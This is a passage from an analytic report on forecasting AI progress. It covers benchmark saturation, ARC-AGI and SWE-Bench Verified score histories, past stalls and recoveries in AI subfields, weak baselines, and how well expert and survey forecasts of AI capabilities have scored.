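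Age had only a weak effect on saturation. Of benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. A likely reason so many young benchmarks count as saturated is that several companies now release systems of similar ability within months of one another. Their scores cluster together, even when they are only in the middle of the scale.

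Some common safeguards against saturation seemed to make no difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks with secret test questions did no better than public ones, but there were only four secret ones. Tests written by experts held up better than other tests of similar age. The researchers gave the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example, but these did not hold out for long.

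### Ceilings fitted to single benchmarks

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted curves to the best scores over time on five well-known benchmarks. For each benchmark, he tried a straight line and two S-curves, the symmetrical logistic and the asymmetrical Gompertz. He chose between them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better.

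| Benchmark | Subject | Record scores | Best curve | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 7 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 8 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval | short programs | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 10 | Line | none |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 9 | Line | none |

A logistic curve with a free floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness has four parameters, which is a lot to estimate from seven or eight scores. On MMLU, the criterion was nearly the same for all three curves, at 25.9 for the logistic, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the line. On GPQA Diamond, the line did clearly worse (29.6 against 16.7), so scores on that benchmark had begun to bend.

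The fitted ceiling of 92% was still too low. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.5% on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, and 17 models above 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, two months before Krakauer's paper, whose data end in December 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because Krakauer took his scores from many reports with different test setups. The ceiling was only about 3.5 points too low, but that is a large error relative to the share of questions AI gets wrong. The ceiling implied that AI would always miss at least 8% of the questions, and the best model missed 4.5%.

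The opposite mistake appears on MATH. A straight line, which has no ceiling, did much better on the criterion than the logistic (36.0 against 43.5). Yet the best models were already scoring about 99% on Math-500, a selection from the same benchmark, so scores had almost no room left to rise. HumanEval's fitted ceiling of 104% is impossible because the score is the percentage of programs that work. A curve fitted to a few scores can therefore set the limit too low or too high, or have no limit.

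None of this shows that AI has stopped getting better at science. Epoch AI's newsletter called GPQA clearly saturated and proposed ways to build tests with more room for improvement. Epoch AI described the classic recipe for a benchmark as text-only questions that are easy to grade, quick to finish and better answered by human experts than by AI, and suggested dropping any one of those conditions. But if a test covers a narrow skill well, such as school arithmetic, a score near the ceiling shows that AI has mastered the skill, and a forecaster should expect little further growth in it.

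### The ARC-AGI benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Scores on two benchmarks from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, rose from near zero to near the maximum. ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, consists of puzzles in which a system must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts a system into small games where it must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

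*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By December, the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for the Anthropic model of that name in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

Straight-line forecasts from these scores would have been wrong in both directions. From May to December 2025 the score rose by about 5 points a month, which implies 78% by the following July, 12 points too low. From December to July it rose by about 7 points a month, which implies 117% by November. The actual gain from July to November was only 5.4 points, which someone who began watching in July could easily have mistaken for a loss of momentum.

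ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that reading. Leading models scored below 1% when it launched, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder, a news site, reports that the record stood at 7.8% before Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in July. Scores on this harder successor to ARC-AGI-2 were therefore rising steeply while ARC-AGI-2 scores were flattening.

How close ARC-AGI-3 scores are to the maximum depends on the test setup. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% under the other. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% with an adapted setup, while the best standard score was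 still about a fifth short of the maximum. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives that score as about 79%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

Test settings may also explain part of the steep climb. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the 7.8% record, could beat Claude Opus 5's score if run with its latest interface and two extra settings. According to The Decoder, ARC-AGI's creator, François Chollet, accepts general-purpose settings available to all customers but not tools built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". A forecaster who draws one trend line through such scores is partly measuring changes in how the models were tested.

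ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, is in the last stage of saturation. In ARC Prize's table for November 2026, five models from three companies have the same score, 98.5%. The index that Akhtar and her co-authors devised would be 1, its maximum.

### The retirement of SWE-Bench Verified

All three causes of a flat score affected SWE-Bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose 2025 scores the AI Digest's forecasters overestimated. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and raises the question of whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown.

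Engineers audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They judged 82 of them (59.4%) so flawed that even a very capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
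- In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 7 had various faults.

If no system could pass those 82 problems, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a best score of 80.9% would be close to it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a lower estimate of the error rate, 5% to 10%, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%.

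OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The problems come from public code, which AI developers use for training, and every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, where the required feature first appeared. Flawed tests were therefore lowering scores while leaked answers raised them, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would mostly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

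Other evidence suggests that coding ability had not stalled during those months. METR's estimate of the leading time horizon, mostly on software tasks, doubled between late 2025 and February 2026, although its margin of error was wide. Part of the flat stretch may have come from the tools that testers gave the models. When Epoch AI upgraded its setup in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with one simple set of tools and 76.2% with another company's product. That 6.4-point gap is larger than the six-month gain that OpenAI had called slow.

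The best models on Vals AI's list, all run with the same simple tools, scored between about 76% and 79% from November 2025 to February 2026. Scores then rose again, and by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%. It failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged nearly impossible.

Neither ceiling estimate held, and it isn't clear why. Newer models may have memorised more of the answers, or become better at guessing what a badly written test requires. They may also be much better at programming. On the 42 problems that take a person between one and four hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 43% and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%, but memorisation or better guessing could also produce that gain.

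The saturation index would not have helped predict the change. It was roughly 0.96 in early 2026, when the first-place score was about 78.8% and the fifth-place score was 76.4%. In September, when those scores were 97.0% and 95.4%, it was about 0.92. A forecaster who took the 0.96 as a sign that progress was over would have missed an 18-point rise in the top score.

OpenAI has since recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced the same switch for its dashboard in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public problems in four programming languages, while SWE-Bench Verified used only Python. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-Bench Verified on new models, so the top score on its list will stay at 97% even if later models are better at coding.

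## AI subfields that stalled, and those that recovered

When scores on a benchmark stop improving, researchers can switch to a harder one within months, but whole research fields have stalled for much longer, sometimes after confident forecasts of success. Those forecasts show extrapolation bias only if the forecasters had a measured trend and expected too much of it to last, though people often cite these episodes as proof that AI forecasters get carried away by recent progress. Someone who predicts a breakthrough without any record of past progress is not extrapolating, so knowing how much of that progress would persist would not have corrected the forecast.

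### Machine translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It used a 250-word dictionary and six rules for word order and choice of meaning. One rule reversed *gyeneral mayor* to give "major general". Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, forecast that machines might handle important subjects in several languages in "five, perhaps three years", according to the Journal of the Franklin Institute's *Electronic Translation* (1954). Hutchins (2004) also records his estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

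Dostert had only one demonstration to extrapolate from, and his own team had written its sentences and then fitted the rules to them. Nobody tracked translation quality over the next decade. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government, complained that the government had no reliable way to measure it. The committee printed passages from four recent systems beside the 1954 sentences and judged the older ones more readable. The 1954 text was simple and hand-picked, which had made the early results "deceptively encouraging".

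In ALPAC's figures, readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers took 21% longer than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the gap but removed the saving, since the US Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. After the government had spent about $20 million in ten years, the committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

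That was also a forecast, and it held for more than twenty years. It may have been partly self-fulfilling, because funding dried up. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions still had translation projects. Around 1990, IBM researchers stopped writing rules and instead estimated translation probabilities from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Internet companies built on that method in the 2000s and replaced it with neural networks from about 2016. By late 2026 machine translation is an everyday tool, but it took about half a century to reach the general public, not five years.

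### Expert systems

An expert system applies if-then rules that programmers collect by interviewing specialists. In 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation began using the best-known one, XCON, to choose the components for computers that customers ordered. XCON grew from several hundred rules to about 6,200 by 1987. Its engineers expected to change about half of those rules every year, so the growth partly reflected increasing maintenance work. Neither the number of rules nor the sales of companies that sold such systems measured how well the programs reasoned.

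The most ambitious forecast came from Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 with a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse. Its planners set a target of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. The final prototypes reached the lower end of that range, but the project did not produce machines that could converse. The forecast relied on the planners' theory that fast inference would produce intelligence, not on extrapolation.

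At the 1984 meeting of the main American AI association, panelists discussing "the dark ages of AI" warned that inflated expectations could cause funding to collapse. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed, and investment in the field shrank.

Expert systems never recovered as a method, though hand-written rules are still used in tax software and hospital alerts. Language models now attempt much of what expert systems were supposed to do, such as answering medical or legal questions, so whether the field recovered depends on whether it is defined by its method or its tasks.

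### Speech recognition

Speech researchers measured their progress better than almost anyone else in AI. They used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2002, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called EARS to improve the transcription of news broadcasts and telephone conversations. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) sets out the programme's targets. For telephone speech, teams had to cut the error rate from a baseline of 27.8% to 22.2% in 2003, 15.6% in 2004, 10.0% in 2005 and 5.6% in 2007, an average reduction of about 27% a year.

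In 2003, teams in EARS, DARPA's speech recognition program, easily beat their target with an error rate of 17.4%, a cut of 37%. Another two years at that pace would have taken the error rate to about 7% by 2005. But the 17.4% came from a system with unlimited computing time, and the best system that kept up with the speaker had an error rate of 25.9%. In 2004, one leading system cut the error rate on the previous year's test by 21%, using ten times as much training data. According to Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, the consensus at a major conference in September 2003 was already that current methods were "running out of steam". DARPA cancelled EARS in March 2005, halfway through the program.

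The yearly targets were conditions for funding, so they are poor evidence of what anyone expected. A better example of extrapolation from the same period is Moore (2003), *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, which plotted error rates on broadcast news against the logarithm of the hours of speech used for training. The points lay close to a straight line. In one set of results, each tenfold increase in training speech cut the error rate by four to five percentage points. Moore extended the lines and found that an error rate near zero would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours. By his estimate, a ten-year-old child has heard about 10,000 hours of speech. He concluded that more data would not be enough and that the field needed methods that changed the slope.

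The slope did change. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers, whose error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard, the standard test of calls between strangers. The system learned mainly from about 2,000 hours of telephone calls. With that much data, Moore's line for lightly supervised training implies an error rate of about 14% on broadcast news, which is usually easier to transcribe than telephone speech. Xiong and colleagues credited neural networks whose basic designs were decades old. Saon, Kurata and colleagues, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, describe the error rate on Switchboard falling from 14% to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8% within a few years.

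The stall in speech recognition lasted from about 2004 until neural networks took over at the start of the 2010s. Part of it was a gap in the test record. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a history of the US standards institute's tests, lists telephone speech up to 2004 and only meetings from 2005 to 2009. Meetings are much harder to transcribe, so a chart that joined the two series would falsely show a collapse in accuracy. Ajot and Garofolo report that the lowest error rates in the 2007 round, with distant microphones and overlapping speakers, were between 40.6% and 49.8%.

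Speech researchers also left a rare record of their own expectations. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, organisers asked attendees at one of the field's workshops when various events would happen. The table, from Moore and Marxer (2023), *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, gives their answers on when speech recognition would be as accurate as the average human transcriber.

| Survey year | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
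|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Years away | 23 | 27 | 26 | 15 | 9 |
| Answered "never" | 9% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 0% |

These experts did not become overly optimistic during the good years. The 1997 answers were so negative that the organisers decided not to publish them, for fear of what funding agencies would think. Pessimism peaked in 2009, just before the recovery, as extrapolation bias would predict after a period of slow growth, but the match is uncertain because the survey did not name a test. In 2021, five years after Microsoft's announcement, the median forecast was still 2030, so most respondents evidently did not think that Switchboard had settled the question. They had good reasons, since the test consists of only 40 calls between native English speakers, and Awni Hannun argued in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) that systems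 still worked only for some people, most of the time. The human benchmark is also uncertain. Xiong and colleagues traced the widely quoted error rate of 4% to a "personal communication", and measured 11.3% for calls between friends and relatives.

As of late 2026, automatic transcription is a standard feature of phones, video captions and meeting software. In March 2004 Bill Gates promised that speech would be "in every device" within ten years. He was roughly right about phones, although Moore notes that in 2007 a computer magazine listed speech recognition among the twenty worst technologies ever.

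### Driverless cars

Companies that test driverless cars in California must report how often the human safety driver takes over. Waymo, which began as Google's project, went from one takeover every 1,244 miles in its 2015 report to one every 5,128 miles in 2016.

| Report year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per takeover | 1,244 | 5,128 | 5,596 | 11,154 | 13,219 |

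If the fourfold yearly improvement had lasted, Waymo's cars would have driven about 360,000 miles between takeovers by 2019. They drove 13,219, because after 2016 the distance doubled about once every two years instead of twice a year. The measure is crude, since companies decide which takeovers count and may move their cars to harder streets as they improve, but a forecast that extended the 2016 trend would still have been far too high.

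Few of the famous forecasts about driverless cars refer to takeover rates, which measure how often a human driver has to take control. In August 2016 Ford promised a driverless ride service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk of Tesla repeatedly gave dates one to three years away. The companies wanted investors, staff and customers, and the round numbers suggest that nobody calculated them from takeover rates. Progress in the underlying technology, especially in recognising objects in images, may have made the forecasts sound plausible, but the companies did not explain in their announcements how they got from that progress to a date.

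The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment in self-driving cars between August 2014 and June 2017. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Self-driving cars recovered gradually, without any single invention, after most of the early investors had left. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, then added cities one at a time. In April 2025 it reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Riders could travel only within mapped areas of a few American cities, so the recovery was real but much smaller than the 2016 announcements described.

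### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked research groups every two years to predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, GDT_TS, averages four percentages:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Each *P* is the share of points along the chain that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A random guess scores between 20 and 30, and a prediction that scores above about 50 usually has the right overall shape.

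Scores in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, rose quickly from a very low start in the first few rounds, then improved little for about fifteen years. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind won by an unusual margin with a system called AlphaFold. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi made the clearest extrapolation in these five histories. If the new trend continued, the problem could count as solved in perhaps two more contests, or four years, with an average score of about 85. He added that there was "no real reason to believe" the trend would continue without new ideas. New protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, so simply waiting for more data would not improve results.

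The advance in protein structure prediction took two years. At the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold's second version had a median score of 92.4. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes that round. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that the advance had compelled the organisers to declare the problem solved for single protein chains. He had been right that the field needed new ideas, since DeepMind had largely redesigned the system, but too cautious about how soon they would come.

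The most successful entries in the 2022 contest all built on AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. AlQuraishi told the journal that "the low-hanging fruit has been picked" and that some of the remaining problems would be harder.

### A neighbouring field that stayed slow

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, and the CASP contest began scoring predictions of them in 2022. The best groups that year did not rely on deep learning. In 2024, the assessors again found that results for RNA and DNA were generally poor. No prediction of a natural RNA structure unlike any already known scored above 0.8 on the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 for a perfect match. The leading entries all came from human experts, not automatic systems.

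The most likely cause of the slow progress in RNA structure prediction is a shortage of data. Laboratories have solved far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins, and accuracy in 2024 depended heavily on whether a closely related structure was already known. Those results are now two years old, and protein scores went from unremarkable to nearly perfect in two years. A forecaster in late 2026 should therefore treat the RNA record as evidence of slow progress only up to 2024, and check the next round of results before assuming that the trend has continued.

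### Promises and extrapolations

Sorting the forecasts by what they rested on changes the usual moral of these stories.

| Forecast | Rested on a measured trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: machine translation in three to five years | No | About fifty years to general public use |
| Fifth Generation, 1982: reasoning computers in ten years | Only for speed | Speed target met, reasoning not |
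| Moore, 2003: near-zero speech errors need at least 600,000 hours | Yes | New methods did much better with less data |
| Ford, 2016: driverless ride service by 2021 | Apparently not | Missed |
| AlQuraishi, 2018: protein problem solved in about four years | Yes | Solved in two |

The overconfident forecasts were promises, while the two that extended a measured trend were too pessimistic. Neither of those two simply assumed that the trend would continue. Moore wanted new methods that would change the slope of his line, and AlQuraishi saw no reason to expect his trend to last without new ideas. The record of AI disappointments is therefore weak evidence that AI forecasters overestimate how long fast growth will last.

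There is some evidence that forecasters would have been wrong to expect exceptional progress to continue. In the two fields with yearly figures, an exceptional year was followed by slower progress. Speech recognition errors fell by 37% and then by 21%, and the distance Waymo's cars drove between human takeovers quadrupled and then rose by 9%. Both comparisons are rough, since the speech tests differed and Waymo's roads may have too, and two cases are too few to estimate how often rapid progress continues.

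### Progress that vanished against better baselines

Forecasters also need to know whether past progress was real. Academic papers usually report progress by comparing a new method with an older one, called the baseline. If researchers choose a weak baseline or tune it poorly, the new method looks better than it is.

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Timothy Armstrong, Alistair Moffat, William Webber and Justin Zobel examined whether search engines had improved. They collected results published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008, all on standard test collections from NIST contests. Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but the researchers found little evidence that search had improved over the decade. The papers' baselines were often worse than the median system in the original contest, and only a handful of experiments beat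 the best original system.

An invented example shows how this can go on for years. Suppose the best system in the original contest scored 0.30. One paper improves a baseline from 0.22 to 0.25, and a later paper improves another from 0.23 to 0.26. A reader who combines these gains of 14% and 13% will think that search has improved by 28%, although the best score is still 0.30.

Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach found a similar problem in recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), they examined 18 neural network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

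Neither result means these fields could not progress. Search improved soon afterwards, when researchers began using language models such as Google's BERT (released in 2018), and the gains held up against strong baselines. Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist who had criticised weak baselines in neural search, published a recantation in 2019.

Overstated growth calls for more shrinkage. In the forecasting rule, the past rate stands for what an area really gained. If part of the difference between areas comes from bad comparisons, that part will not carry over, because it was never there. When the errors are unrelated to the true gains, the right persistence to use is

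usable persistence = true persistence × (variance of true gains / variance of reported gains)

If true persistence is 0.6 and half of the variance in reported gains does not reflect real progress, the forecaster should use 0.3. A shared benchmark with one leaderboard avoids this problem, since every system is tested on the same questions and the record rises only when a system beats it. Leaked answers and changes in test settings can still inflate the scores.

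### Which stalls people remember

Almost nobody noticed the decade-long stall in search-engine research. Researchers kept publishing improvements, and there was no government report, bankrupt company or prominent forecast to expose the stall. The number of other fields that have had a similar stall is unknown, because finding one takes a study like Armstrong's. The famous cases became well known through loud promises or large losses, so a collection of them will make stalls seem to accompany broken promises more often than they do.

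Choosing fields because they stalled also determines the answer in advance, since every field on such a list had growth that did not last. To estimate how often rapid progress lasts, a researcher would need to list all the fields that were advancing quickly at some past date, using only what people knew then, and follow each one forward. Chan and his co-authors did this for companies by including every one listed on the exchanges, whether or not it later became famous.

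The number of stalled AI fields that have recovered depends on the date of the count, even when each count is accurate for its time. In 2005, someone would have listed machine translation, expert systems, speech recognition and protein structure as stalled, with translation perhaps beginning to recover. By 2017, translation and speech had recovered, but protein structure still looked like a hard problem with slow progress. Today all of these fields except expert systems have recovered, and expert systems have too if language models count as their successors.

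Ongoing stalls also distort estimates of how long stalls last, because their final length is unknown. Suppose three stalls ended after 6, 10 and 20 years, and two others have lasted 15 and 40 years so far. The median of the finished stalls is 10 years, but leaving out the ongoing ones biases the estimate toward short stalls, since long ones are less likely to have finished. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. They handle it by counting each patient for as long as they observed them.

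| Years into the stall | Stalls still under observation | Ended at that point | Share still stalled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

This method gives a median stall of 20 years, twice the estimate from the finished cases alone. With only five cases, the figure would be very uncertain, as would any estimate from the five real histories.

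No systematic count of stalled AI subfields appears to exist. The closest substitute is Ott and colleagues' classification of benchmark histories by shape. Flat stretches were common in those histories, and a good share of them later ended in a jump. But a benchmark is much narrower than a field, and researchers can abandon one while the field moves on. A proper count would need a list of tasks and rules for when progress has stopped and resumed, all fixed before looking at the outcomes. Until someone does this, the claims that most AI stalls end and that most AI booms end in a stall are impressions drawn from a few well-known cases.

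## How forecasts for separate AI capabilities have scored

Ford gave a date for its driverless cars without showing how it arrived at it. Since 2022, several groups have collected better evidence by asking people to forecast numbers or probabilities for named AI tasks by set deadlines, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Most of the forecasts were too low, which is a level error. There is less evidence on spread error, and it is mixed.

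### Five benchmarks in 2025

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 comes closest to a proper test, because one group forecast several benchmarks for the same date. Between 345 and 380 of its 421 respondents answered each benchmark question. The table uses the starting scores, median forecasts and year-end results that Epoch AI published. Gains are in percentage points, except on RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Starting score | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Outcome minus forecast |
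|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 55% | 33 | 25.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 27 | 47 | 20 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 35.5 | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 38 | 38.7 | 0.7 |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. A score of 0 means the AI system did not improve its starting code, and 1 means it matched a strong reference solution, so a system that beats the reference scores above 1.

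Forecasts of the average gain were slightly too low. Across the four percentage benchmarks, the median respondent expected an average gain of 33.4 points, and the actual average was 39.9. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. They judged their uncertainty well, since about 81% of those ranges contained the result across the five benchmarks.

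The forecasters did worse at predicting how gains would differ between areas. They expected the smallest gain on Cybench, which had the second largest, and overestimated only SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best scores on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath, so extrapolation bias should have made forecasts for those two too high compared with the rest. On average, forecasts for those two were 3.2 points too high, while forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were 16.3 points too low. This fits the bias, although the FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right.

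### What respondents knew when they answered

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate because it mixed early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after it opened. AI Futures Project counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The early group's median was about 30 points below the final score of 40.7%, and the later group's was about 10 points above it. People who had seen o3's jump expected too much further progress, as extrapolation bias predicts.

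But some of the forecasts started from the wrong score. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), who ran the survey, explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that o3's reported 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified was its best result out of five attempts at each problem. The survey allowed only one attempt, and the best eligible score at the time was 62%. On Cybench they told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1, an earlier OpenAI model. On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported 24% for o3, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, later measured about 18.7%.

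Suppose respondents made their forecasts by adding a gain to the starting score they had seen. The table shows how large their errors would have been if they had added the same gain to the comparable score.

| Benchmark | Score respondents saw | Comparable score | Outcome minus forecast | With the comparable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 20 | 10 |
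| FrontierMath (after o3) | 24% | 18.7% | about −10 | about −5 |

On this assumption, the overestimate on SWE-Bench Verified disappears, and the other two misses shrink by half. The assumption is crude, because the organisers updated the reference scores only several weeks after the survey opened, and some people who forecast SWE-Bench Verified were still working from 55%. Even so, mistaken beliefs about scores at the time of the survey explain a good part of the apparent errors in forecasting progress.

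OSWorld's developers keep changing the test, and a July 2025 update altered most of the tasks, so scores from before and after it are hard to compare. Epoch AI also raised the year-end record from 66.3% to 72.6% after it first published the results, which doubled the forecasters' error. OSWorld is the only benchmark here with a usable earlier trend. The best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year, or roughly 18 points a year. The median respondent expected progress to be about twice as fast in 2025, but actual progress was faster still.

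### Why five benchmarks settle little

Written explanations from a few dozen respondents suggest that they reasoned differently about each benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and that AI companies were working hard on this test. The survey's largest miss was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, which would suggest that their models could help attackers. Others contributed to the miss by calling the test hard and not extending its trend.

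Measuring progress in benchmark points could also produce this pattern without any extrapolation bias, because scores climb fastest in the middle of the scale even when ability grows steadily. In the earlier example, a forecaster who repeated last year's gain would be too low at first, predicting 42% when the outcome was 50%, and too high two years later, predicting 96% when the outcome was 88%. In the survey, forecasts were too low for OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 24.5% and 35%, and too high for SWE-Bench Verified, which started above 50%.

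The result also depends on the unit used to measure gains. In percentage points, the correlation between forecast and actual gains on the four benchmarks is −0.19, so respondents seem to have had no idea which areas would gain most. Ho and colleagues' formula is based on a different scale, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), where *s* is the score as a fraction. On that scale the correlation is 0.77, mostly because FrontierMath's rise from 2% becomes by far the largest gain, as respondents expected. Neither correlation is strong evidence, because each is based on only four data points.

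### How far too low

Forecasts that look further ahead have missed by more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

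| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unlikely event proves little about a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen. Four such results in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four independent surprises, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed on all of them. The experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the outcomes still surprised them. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

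The institute compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. If the participants' main error had been extrapolating recent trends too far, the trend rule should have done worse than they did. This is only mild evidence against such a bias, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those.

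*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same institute's monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date almost as soon as the experts made them.

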